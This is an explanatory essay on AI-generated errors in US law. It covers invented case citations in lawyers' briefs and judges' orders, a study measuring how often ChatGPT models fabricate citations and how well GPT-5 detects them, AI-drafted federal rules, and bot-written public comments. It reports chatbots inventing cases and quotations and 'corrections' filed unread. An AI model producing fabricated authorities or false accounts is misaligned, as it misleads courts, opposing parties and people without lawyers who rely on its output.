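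In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, a lawyer used ChatGPT to improve his briefs and did not check the results. The court itself discovered that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel’s AI Hallucinations?* (2025). Opposing counsel had neither noticed the fabrications nor reported them to the court. When they asked for their legal fees, the court refused, and LawNext (2025) interprets the decision as faulting them for both failures.

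The Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, made a similar complaint in *Dec v. Mullin* in March 2026. A lawyer had copied citations from an earlier brief without verifying them, and some of the cases did not exist. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) reports that the court criticised the lawyer and, more gently, the opponents who had failed to catch the errors. Such copying can spread an invented case to briefs written without AI. In another case, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a lawyer admitted that he had not reviewed the cases his opponent cited. The judge objected that the court should not be left as "the last line of defense".

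While reviewing a motion to exclude evidence in May 2026, Louisiana federal judge Jerry Edwards found seven quotations that misrepresented earlier rulings or did not appear in them, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A law clerk had already caught other invented quotations in the lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Edwards fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of the motion, which evidently did not depend on the false quotations.

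These cases show that paid opposing lawyers can overlook even invented precedents and quotations. They do not show how often this happens, because each came to light when a judge noticed the errors, and nobody would have written about errors that the judge also missed. Judges make these errors too. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes court orders that contained false citations of the judges' own, which the section on court orders covers.

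### What an opponent gains by checking

Lawyers may skip these checks because their clients pay for them. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases and the opposing lawyer charges $300 an hour. If she can look up each case in two minutes, confirming that all 30 exist costs her client $300. If one brief in 50 contains an invented case, her clients will pay about $15,000 for each such brief she finds. The extra cost is lower than this because she would read the most important cases anyway, but she may never open a case that her opponent mentions only in passing.

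Finding a fake citation can help a lawyer's side. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes it as a significant advantage, and courts sometimes make the other side pay for the work it causes. In the October 2025 opinion that Barago describes, the court awarded the plaintiff's lawyer fees for work on the false citations, but the award covered work done after the lawyer had filed a response to the motion. Awards like this repay a lawyer for dealing with a fake she has already found, but nobody repays her clients for the time she spends searching the other 49 briefs.

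*Noland* also penalizes lawyers for failing to check an opponent's citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports that judges have refused fees or other relief to lawyers who missed an opponent's fabricated citations in at least two cases. *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty*, a Bloomberg Government commentary, concludes that courts now treat detection as part of professional competence. That seems premature, because denying relief to a lawyer who missed a fake citation is a milder step than imposing a duty to find it. The threat of losing fees also matters only to lawyers who expect to request them, and only if the opposing brief contains a fake citation that the court later discovers.

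An opponent might also stay quiet because she expects to win anyway, or because she doubts her own citations. In a 2025 Mississippi case, according to Blaze News, the judge found that both sides had submitted nonexistent citations and cancelled the trial.

If the lawyer in the example spent 20 minutes reading each of the 30 cases to find misrepresentations, her client would owe $3,000 instead of $300. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 documented errors and found that 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. If opponents look cases up more often than they read them, the true share of misrepresentations is higher than 26%.

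### How often chatbots invent cases

The number of false citations that reach a court depends on how often drafting tools produce them. Liu and colleagues tested eight generations of ChatGPT models, from late 2023 to November 2025, on the same 92 drafting tasks. Each model had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so people without lawyers were likely to use it. The researchers built the tasks from real filings in which courts had found AI-invented citations. One task asked for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a plaintiff should have to pay court fees.

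The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the researchers checked against CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial one. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if the case name did not match the reference. They did not count real cases that failed to support the argument, so the results understate the total error rate.

About 25% of the citations from the earlier GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. That rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

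If each of 20 citations in a brief had an independent 1.23% chance of being false, about 22% of briefs would contain at least one false citation. At 6.57%, about 74% would. False citations probably cluster in certain briefs, which would make both figures lower.

Newer models also tend to cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones. GPT-3.5 models cited mostly landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 citations by later courts. The median for one GPT-4o model was 105. An opponent is less likely to know an obscure case from memory, so she has to look it up to discover that it is invented or misdescribed.

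These results don't show what share of AI-assisted briefs contain false citations, because the tasks came from filings that had already gone wrong and many lawyers check their drafts. They also don't cover models released in 2026. In May 2026 Liu and colleagues argued that better models would not solve the problem by themselves. Charlotin's quarterly figures have dropped since then, which gives some reason to doubt that, though the drop could be due to more careful lawyers rather than better models.

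Specialist tools reduce the risk but don't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer. These rates can't be compared with the Princeton rates, which count only the most obvious citation errors. According to Vaquill, a lawyer in *United States v. Farris* admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product, and the Sixth Circuit wrote that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies.

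### Automated citation checking

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can find the errors it makes, using 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting, and planted errors in half of the excerpts. The other 300 texts were statements about what a court had decided, written by language models for an earlier study. Liu and colleagues checked these statements by hand and could confirm only 42 as correct.

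They then gave five models tools to look up citations in CourtListener, open an opinion, search its text and search the web. Each model could keep a running record of the citations it had confirmed, and had up to 30 steps for each text. GPT-5, released in August 2025, did best overall. The table shows the share of each type of error that GPT-5 found, which is the detection rate (d) in the inspection formula.

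| Type of error | What is wrong | Found by GPT-5 | Found by the other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | The reference leads to no real case | 100% | 58–97% |
| Mismatched case name | The name and the reference belong to different cases | 97.1% | 53–94% |
| Wrong page | The cited page does not support the quotation or claim | 18.2% | 16–26% |
| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the opinion | 82.6% | 33–67% |
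| Misrepresented content | The case does not support the claim | 84.0% | 50–56% |

The test used 390 of the texts, so some of these figures are uncertain by ten percentage points or more. The planted errors also differ from those in real filings. For example, the researchers created misquotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms, and these are probably harder to spot than entirely invented quotations.

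Overall, GPT-5 found 82.8% of the errors (its recall), compared with 63.1% when it had no search tools. The 82.8% may be slightly high, since weighting the five rates in the table by how common each error was in the full collection gives an average of about 78%. One likely reason for the higher figure is that the researchers counted flagged passages, so two flags on the same error could both count as successes.

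False alarms were a bigger weakness, since only 47.6% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained an error (its precision). The F1 score combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 2 × 0.476 × 0.828 / (0.476 + 0.828), or about 60.5%, compared with 100% for a perfect checker.

An even larger share of the flags on a real brief would probably be false alarms, because far fewer of its citations would be wrong than in the collection, where about a quarter contained an error. Based on the published figures, GPT-5 raised roughly three false alarms for every ten sound citations. At that rate, a brief with 40 sound citations and one bad one would trigger about 12 false alarms, with an 83% chance that the bad citation was also flagged. A clerk who needed ten minutes to clear each false alarm would spend two hours on them.

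A court could avoid most of this work by using the software only to check whether cases exist. CourtListener lacked about 10% of the citations in the briefs the researchers collected, mostly because those cases had only Westlaw or Lexis references. In the test, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 24% of such citations, and Qwen3.5, a weaker model, flagged 66%. If these were GPT-5's only false alarms about existence, the brief with 40 sound citations would produce about one, which a clerk with Westlaw could clear in a minute or two.

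Speed and reliability are still obstacles to checking everything. GPT-5 reached its limit of 30 steps on more than a third of the texts, although a typical one contained only two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000 citations. But the software also found more than ten mistakes that nobody had planted in the old briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. Newer models may well be faster and raise fewer false alarms.

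Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could screen documents at filing or even before. This would be a police patrol that covers every filing, so in the inspection formula, s would be 1, and d would be close to 1 for nonexistent cases. It would also protect people who cannot check an opposing lawyer's brief themselves. Law clerks could then spend more time checking whether the real cases cited support the arguments, which takes much more reading.

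Lawyers could run the same software before they file. Invented cases would then become rare, but a lawyer who only wants to pass the screen could replace each one with a real case he has not read. The Louisiana lawyer did something similar when he asked Claude to fix his false quotations and filed the result unread.

Free access to the law would improve both human and automated checking. GPT-5 missed most wrong page numbers largely because free American databases omit the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers that can charge up to $100 per search. Canada has a free public database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, and one Canadian tribunal has remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". A tenant in Toronto can therefore look up a suspicious citation at home, but a tenant in Chicago who finds nothing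 in a free database may not know whether the case is invented or just missing from the database.

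## Court orders drafted with AI

A judge who notices a false citation in a brief can disregard it, but the parties have to obey a court order that contains one until somebody changes the order. A complaint about the order normally goes first to the judge who signed it, who then has to rule on their own embarrassing mistake.

### How AI text gets into an order

American federal judges employ law clerks, many of them recent graduates, to research cases and draft opinions, and some also take on law students as interns. If a clerk or intern uses a chatbot, the judge may unknowingly sign an order containing AI-generated text. This happened in two federal cases that became public in July 2025.

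Some judges use AI themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI in Judicial* (2026) quotes an appeals court's remark about a district judge who told the Wall Street Journal that he had used AI to supplement his work on a Texas election case. The appeals court was not certain that he meant the case it was reviewing. Without the interview, the parties might never have had reason to ask whether he had used AI.

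AI text can also come from one of the parties. Judges in many American courts ask the winning side to draft an order for them to sign. This saves the judge time, but the drafter is then the party with the most to gain from the wording. Three former employees of Henry County Schools in Georgia sued for race discrimination, and the trial judge refused to dismiss their cases. Their attorney had written the judge's order. In June 2026 the Georgia Court of Appeals found that the order relied on at least one invented case, according to CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations after Henry County*. The court called the attorney's submission "troubling" and the judge's failure to notice "regrettable". Another Georgia trial judge had signed a proposed order with fabricated authorities in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a 2025 case.

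The Court of Appeals reversed parts of the Henry County order and sent the federal discrimination claims back for the trial judge to reconsider under the correct legal standards. It found several legal errors besides the invented case, so it might well have done the same even if every citation had been real.

### The Mississippi order

In April 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued. On 20 July District Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that stopped the state from enforcing parts of the law.

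*Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) lists the errors in the order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case, including the Mississippi Library Association. It contained an unsupported claim that three universities had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law. It quoted the law as banning "critical race theory" and three other things, but the quoted phrases do not appear in the law. It also cited declarations (formal written statements) by four people who do not appear in the court's records.

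Lawyers in the case were almost certain to notice some of the errors, since they knew who their clients were. Both sides did notice errors, according to Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order blocking* (2025). The state, which had lost, asked Wingate on 22 July to correct them, and the plaintiffs did not oppose the request.

Wingate granted it the next day. He removed the order from the docket (the public list of filings in a case) and replaced it with a corrected version still dated 20 July. News From The States reported that the state then asked him to restore the original, arguing that the appeals court would need a complete record. He refused on 1 August, calling the errors "clerical" and writing that "no further explanation is warranted", words that Senator Chuck Grassley later quoted back to him. Grassley (2025) also pointed out that a month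 after the refusal, a magistrate judge in another of Wingate's cases made a lawyer explain under oath how nonexistent authorities had got into a brief.

### The New Jersey order

Judge Julien Neals's errors were harder to spot. On 30 June 2025 he refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit against CorMedix, a biopharmaceutical company. The defendants' lawyers wrote to him on 22 July that his opinion attributed two quotations to their clients that nobody alleged they had made. One was that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". Grassley (2025) recounts in a separate letter to Neals that the lawyers also found quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited for them, and that the opinion described judges as refusing to dismiss cases they had in fact dismissed.

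These errors could have affected the decision. A securities case often depends on what a company told investors, and a list of judges who refused to dismiss similar cases gives a judge a reason to refuse again.

Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the defendants' lawyers wrote, telling the parties that it had been "entered in error". On 19 August he issued a more accurate opinion with the same result, so the lawyers still had to defend the case.

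The reason no one complained for 22 days is unclear. Damien Charlotin, who runs the database of AI errors in court cases, told The Washington Times (2025) that the errors came to light after lawyers tried to cite the opinion as a precedent in another case. If so, the errors were discovered partly because strangers could read the opinion and had a use for it, which is seldom true of a letter about one person's benefits.

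Only four of the nearly 250 cases in Charlotin's database at the time, including these two, concerned errors in judges' own rulings. A judge who finds an invented case in a brief will often write about it, but an invented case in her own order usually becomes known only if she admits it or a higher court finds it. The count therefore does not show that judges make fewer such errors than lawyers do.

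### What the Senate inquiry drew out

Both judges acted within a day of the lawyers' complaints, but neither publicly explained how the errors happened. On 6 October Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent Wingate nine questions and Neals eight. He asked whether anyone had used AI, who had checked the orders, and why the public could no longer see the originals. Both judges answered within about two weeks, through the director of the Administrative Office of the US Courts.

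Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise information from the docket. Neals (2025) wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the policies of the judge's chambers and the intern's law school. An anonymous source had already told Reuters much of this about Neals's case, in New Jersey. Both judges said, in partly identical wording, that an early draft had reached the docket by mistake before the usual review.

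If that is right, the ordinary checks worked and somebody merely posted the wrong file. The corrected Mississippi order gives some reason to doubt this, because it still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a 1974 appeals-court decision that does not exist. Either the replacement also skipped the usual review, or the review missed an invented case.

Wingate explained that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm certain information, not a mistake in the core legal reasoning. The two are hard to separate when the case is about what a law bans and the order misquotes that law. Both judges wrote that they had removed the original orders so that nobody, particularly people without lawyers, would rely on them. That is a fair concern, but a court could also address it by stamping "withdrawn" on every page and leaving the order public.

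Grassley got some details wrong. He wrote that Neals's new opinion did not mention the withdrawn one, but Neals pointed to a footnote acknowledging that he had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". That footnote does not mention AI or the false quotations. Grassley also wrote that Wingate replaced his order after media scrutiny. By the dates in Grassley's letter, Wingate replaced the order five days before the first news report the letter cites on the case, so the state's motion was probably enough by itself to prompt the change.

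The judges adopted different safeguards. Wingate now has a second law clerk independently review every draft, and his staff print each cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. This is a small police patrol that covers every order. The printouts should expose nonexistent cases, which can't be printed from Westlaw, but the second clerk would still have to compare the draft with the complaint to notice false plaintiffs. Neals also strengthened his review process and put his previously verbal ban on AI in writing. A written ban is clearer, but the intern had already broken both the verbal ban and the law school's strict policy.

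Guidance for the federal courts as a whole remained advisory. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that its interim guidance, sent to all courts on 31 July, recommended that judges and staff verify everything an AI tool produces and consider whether to disclose its use. The office acknowledged that it did not systematically track cases in which judges took action over suspected AI use in court filings. It mentioned no count of errors in judges' own orders.

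### The Fifth Circuit's decision

On 19 August 2025 Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the court decides the case. The injunction incorporated the corrected restraining order by reference, including its citation of the nonexistent *Cousins* case. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi.

Before the hearing on 31 August 2026, the appeals judges told the lawyers to be ready to discuss giving the case to another judge, "especially in light of the use of AI by the district court", according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*. Brewer (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* that one appeals judge asked at the hearing whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision. It is hard to judge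 whether such an error is material because nobody can rerun the decision without the fake citations to see whether the district judge would have ruled the same way.

On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the panel vacated the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge. Judge Jerry Smith wrote the opinion and Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined it (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, so she agreed with the result but did not endorse the reasons.

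The Fifth Circuit vacated Wingate's injunction on legal grounds that had nothing to do with AI. The plaintiffs had challenged the law as a whole. For such challenges under the First Amendment, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* requires a court to work out everything the law covers, then compare its unconstitutional applications with its constitutional ones. The challengers win only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the rest. Wingate had treated this test as satisfied because the plaintiffs named programmes and books that were "arguably on the chopping block". Smith replied that this "does not come close" (Stieber, 2026, *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use*).

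The panel left the next judge to decide whether the law is constitutional, and gave ten pages of instructions on how to read the law and which precedents to apply. A lawyer for the plaintiffs explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) that the blocked parts of the law would take effect seven days after the deadline for requesting a rehearing passed or the court refused a request.

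Smith's remarks on AI are much harsher than his legal analysis required. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) quotes him calling the proceedings "a botch job" and accusing the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", of manipulating the law. The second remark is an insult, not a finding about who wrote what. Wingate has admitted AI use only in the original restraining order, and nobody has shown that AI produced the legal reasoning in the injunction.

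The panel's reason for reassigning the case is less clear. Smith attributed the decision to "extraordinarily grave errors", which could cover both the fabrications and the legal mistakes. But appeals courts routinely correct legal mistakes, and Arrington reports that the Fifth Circuit describes reassignment as an extraordinary power that it rarely uses. The fabrications and Wingate's refusal to explain them therefore probably persuaded the panel. The opinion imposed no penalty on him, although lawyers who file invented citations often face fines.

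### Who noticed, and who had to answer

| Error | Who raised it | Time to correction | Who corrected it | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi: false parties, quotations and declarations | The state's lawyers, after 2 days | 3 days | Wingate | None at first; AI use admitted after three months |
| Mississippi: nonexistent *Cousins* case | Mississippi Today, within days | 15 months | The Fifth Circuit, by vacating the injunction | The appeals court's opinion; Wingate's letter did not mention it |
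| New Jersey: false quotations and case outcomes | The defendants' lawyers, after 22 days | Withdrawn after 23 days, replaced after 50 | Neals | "Entered in error" at first; AI use admitted after 16 weeks |
| Georgia: invented case in the Henry County order | The Court of Appeals, on the school district's appeal | June 2026, when the appeal ended | The Court of Appeals | The appeals court's opinion |

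Of the three errors with known dates, the *Cousins* citation took by far the longest to come to light in court, although it was the easiest for an outsider to check. Mississippi Today reported in July 2025 that its journalists had searched for the case and could not find it. Wingate did not remove the citation, Grassley did not ask about it specifically, and by the Fifth Circuit's account it came to light at the hearing 13 months later. The newspaper's report was public, but no court had a duty to answer it. By contrast, a motion from the state's lawyers about other errors in the same order got a response in a day.

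Neither judge changed the outcome when he corrected his own order. Wingate's restraining order continued to block the law, and Neals again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. Only appeals courts changed outcomes. The fabrications may have made no difference to the two judges, but a judge who has already announced a result has an obvious reason to reach it again.

### What most recipients of decisions lack

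Having a lawyer made the most immediate difference. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* advises litigants to check every adverse decision for hallucinations, since this costs less than an appeal. The loser has a better reason to look up the citations than a lawyer reading an opponent's brief, because an invented authority might reopen the decision. But she would be accusing the judge who will rule on the rest of her case. That may be why the state called its motion one to "clarify" and "correct".

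In a speech the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley similarly said that both orders involved sophisticated parties who could push back, and feared that "the truth may never have come to light" if the victim had been poor or had no lawyer. Counts of known cases cannot test this because they leave out errors that were never discovered.

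The public docket also helped, but only because a party in each case had attached the original order to a later filing. Both judges removed their flawed orders from public view. Smith wrote that his court was "lucky" to have the Mississippi copy. Without it, the appeals judges could have read the corrected order and found *Cousins*, but they would have had much less evidence of the 11 false plaintiffs and the four unknown witnesses.

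The order was also subject to review by a higher court, which had no part in writing it and no reason to protect it. A tenant who challenges a refusal of rent support may instead have to ask the same office to reconsider first, and she may reach an independent tribunal only if she persists. If the office posts its letters on a website and replaces a faulty one with a corrected version, she also loses the evidence unless she saved the original. The office could prevent this by keeping every superseded letter in her online file, marked as withdrawn, with the reason for the change.

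## Public comment on AI-drafted rules

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, US federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments from anyone, and answer the significant ones when they issue the final rule. This procedure, called notice-and-comment, is a form of fire-alarm oversight that can correct an error before the rule takes effect and harms anyone. The parties to a court order can only look for errors after the judge has signed it, when it already binds them.

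### What each step can expose

A proposed rule contains the text that would enter the Code of Federal Regulations and a preamble explaining the reasons for it. Any reader can look up the preamble's references or notice that the text cites a section that does not exist. Readers can check more if they also have the evidence. Ascher explains in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that lawyers have long read the Administrative Procedure Act to require agencies to disclose the "critical factual material" behind a proposal and the assumptions of any computer model they used. Suppose a preamble claims that a brake sensor would prevent 40 crashes a year, but the crash data support only 14. An engineer at a truck manufacturer who has the data can repeat the calculation and find the mistake.

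Commenters can also supply what a draft left out. If a drafting tool omits an option from a proposed rule, an engineer can suggest it in a comment, whereas nobody outside a minister's office can tell when the tool omits one from a private memo. If the engineer's point is significant, the agency has to explain any disagreement with it. She may also know that a sensor fails in extreme cold, which no document available to the tool mentioned.

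Commenters can also check the agency's answers against what they wrote. If the final preamble credits the engineer with a view she never expressed, she will see the error immediately. But the comment period will have closed by then, so she would have to petition the agency or sue.

Errors that enter between the proposal and the final rule are harder to stop. Courts require a second round of comment if the final rule differs from the proposal in ways the public could not have anticipated, but one new reference would seldom be enough to require it. If an agency replaced fabricated sources with real studies that did not support the text, as officials did in the MAHA report, commenters would not see the new sources until the rule was law.

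| Step | What outsiders can check | Errors they can expose | Errors likely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | The text, reasons and references | Fabricated citations, wrong cross-references, missing provisions | Real sources that do not support the claim, if nobody reads them |
| Supporting material | Data, studies and models | Misstated sources, faulty calculations | Mistakes in evidence the agency did not disclose |
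| Comments | The draft against commenters' own knowledge | Omitted evidence and options | Harm to people who do not follow rulemaking |
| Answers to comments | The agency's account of each argument | Misread or ignored comments | Misreadings that the commenter never looks up |
| Final rule | Changes since the proposal | New errors, but only after the rule is final | Stated reasons that are not the real ones |

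### The Transportation Department's plan

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation attended a demonstration of AI tools for writing rules. ProPublica described it the following month, using department records and interviews with six employees. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter took a topic from the audience and had Gemini produce something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document that opens a comment period. One employee said the draft appeared to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

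Three attendees said the presenter showed little concern about hallucinations. He expected staff to catch them. One employee took this to mean their job would be to "proofread this machine product".

The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said at a January meeting that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule. He said that within 30 days, the department could go from an idea to a complete draft ready for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews significant rules before publication. ProPublica reports that writing and revising complex rules can take months or years. According to the meeting notes, Zerzan did not want a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said. "We're flooding the zone."

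The 30 days would not include the comment period, so the plan would not itself shorten the time for comment, but it could leave commenters with too much to read. Suppose a road-safety group has one analyst, who needs a month to check a proposal properly. She can check half of the proposals if the department publishes 24 a year, but only a tenth if AI drafting raises that to 120. She could skim more of them, but she would then mostly catch errors that are visible on the page.

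The department also has fewer people to check its drafts. ProPublica found that the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since Trump returned to office. Its rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals, so an error could injure people before anyone complained.

The reporting does not establish how far the department means to remove people from decisions. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026), Ascher argues that officials want language models to do the deciding, and cites a prediction that humans will merely monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". An official at the department's transit agency made that prediction at a separate event, while speaking about AI adoption in general. The presenter's figure of 80% to 90% is better evidence, but the claim is about the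 work of writing. An agency could in principle make every policy choice first and then let the tool write the explanation. But staff who have not written the explanation may never discover that a choice lacks support.

### What the public can find out about AI use

ProPublica reported that the department had already used AI to draft a then-unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule, citing an employee who had heard about the rule in a briefing. Commenters have had no official way to learn whether the department used Gemini to draft a given proposal. Administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling writes that agencies are using AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge it in specific rulemakings (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Since AI text can pass undetected, people who want to challenge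 its use do not know which rules to challenge.

Other evidence suggests that adoption is uneven. The Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations for repeal and draft regulatory documents (Ascher, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, 2026). But the National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) examined the 82 entries in the Environmental Protection Agency's list of AI uses and judged adoption "much more aspirational than real". Many of the current uses were routine, such as scheduling and document comparison. Two federal technology officials also doubted the Transportation Department's claim to be leading a wider effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

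Congress requires agencies to publish these lists of AI uses. A list can show that an agency has a drafting tool, but not whether the agency used it for a particular rule. Governing for Impact, the legal policy group where Ascher works, tried to find this out by commenting on a proposed Office of Personnel Management rule about the status of federal employees. The group asked whether the office had used AI, which product it had used, what prompts staff had entered, what the output was, and how staff had checked it. Ascher concedes that the disclosure requirements may not cover every use of AI, but argues that an agency probably has to give a reasoned response to a comment that makes a legal case for disclosure.

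Other groups have gone to court for records. Student Defense, which represents student borrowers, sued the Education Department in October 2025. Its press release refers to the department's "alleged use" of AI to review and answer comments, but Student Defense's *Complaint* (2025) states only that reports indicate agencies may use AI this way and that the department had not answered a request for records. The lawsuit is therefore evidence only that the public cannot find out whether the department used AI. Democracy Forward, another legal group, sued four agencies that month over AI tools for deregulation, and the case was still unresolved in spring 2026, according to Skerry's memo *Don't Believe the Hype* (2026). Skerry wrote it for Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking but wants agencies that use it anyway to label the resulting documents.

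A label on AI-drafted text would tell readers where to spend their time, though they could catch a fabricated citation without one by searching for the source. The prompts would reveal more. If an official asked for "five safety reasons to repeal this rule", a commenter could reasonably doubt that safety was why the agency wanted to repeal it.

Agencies may not keep the prompts used to draft a rule. The National Archives has advised them that they need not follow recordkeeping rules when AI is used for "personal convenience" (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). Drafting an entire rule doesn't sound like personal convenience, but an official who asks a chatbot to rework one weak paragraph might think it is, and that paragraph could contain the error.

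### Whose comments change rules

Exposing an error in a proposed rule is different from changing the policy. Suppose an agency proposes to limit truck drivers to nine hours a day and cites a study that does not exist. A commenter proves this, and the agency deletes the citation but keeps the limit. A trucking association, which has found no errors, then persuades the agency to allow ten hours because nine would be too expensive.

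Most research on comments concerns influence of the second sort, and the best-known results predate AI drafting by many years. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined about 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, comparing what commenters wanted with how each rule changed between the proposal and the final version. Agencies appeared to change rules as business commenters wanted, but not as other commenters wanted. *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (Golden, 1998) examined 11 rules and did not find that business had undue influence.

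Yackee and Yackee's result is an association across a few dozen rules, so it does not show that business comments caused the changes. Companies may send better evidence, or agencies may have been moving in that direction anyway. The result also does not measure how many errors commenters found. If companies have the engineers and economists to check an agency's figures, some of their influence could come from being right. They would still have no reason to report an error that saves them money, such as a low estimate of how often a pipeline valve leaks, and people who live near the pipeline may not know the rule exists.

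The number of comments probably matters less than many commenters expect. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* explains that the laws behind regulatory decisions generally do not call for agencies to count opinions, or do not allow it. Agencies want substantive and technical information, and commenters are not a representative sample of the public. Most observers have therefore dismissed mass campaigns as an influence on agencies, although the law professor Nina Mendelson is a notable exception. The dismissive view seems right for finding errors, since one comment showing that a study does not exist is as useful as 10,000, provided that somebody at the agency reads it.

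### Comments written by AI

Fake comments were a problem before language models could write convincing ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. More than 8.5 million came from a campaign led by broadband companies, according to a New York Attorney General's investigation described in Nextgov's *Spamming democracy* (2023). The companies paid marketing firms to find supporters, and many of the firms faked people's consent. The Attorney General also traced 7.7 million comments opposing the repeal to one college student, who used software to generate names and addresses.

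Two years later Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, tested whether a machine could both write and submit the comments. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) describes how he used an early language model to produce 1,001 comments on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme. He submitted them through the federal website, where they made up more than half of all comments received, and then told officials so that they could disregard them. People who tried to tell his comments from human ones did no better than chance. Current models write far better than the one he used.

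More recently, Southern California's regional air regulator considered a rule to phase out gas-powered appliances. Its board rejected the proposal after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it, according to Skerry, who relies on a February 2026 Los Angeles Times report. The comments may not have caused the rejection, but the volume of comments could plausibly matter more there than at a federal agency, because many of the board's members are local elected officials who vote on each rule.

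AI-generated comments raise three separate problems that people often discuss as one. A comment may carry the name of somebody who does not exist or never agreed to it. A campaign may send thousands of versions of one argument from people who did agree. Or a person may use a chatbot to express her own view, much as complainants do in individual cases. Skerry presents the California comments as an example of how hard it is to tell people who use AI from bots. Those comments were an efficient letter-writing campaign if the named residents had approved them, and impersonation if they had not, regardless of how well they were written.

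Some comments lose little of their value when the commenter's identity is false. If a bot with an invented name points out that a cited study does not exist, staff can confirm it in minutes, and the agency should want to know. Identity matters when a comment depends on personal experience, so "I am a nurse, and this form takes me three hours" is evidence only if a real nurse wrote it.

Mass duplication mostly harms people whose comments staff do not reach. At one minute each, reading 20,000 comments takes about 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of one employee's time. With form letters, staff could read one copy and set the rest aside, but a language model can word every copy differently, so simple text-matching no longer groups them.

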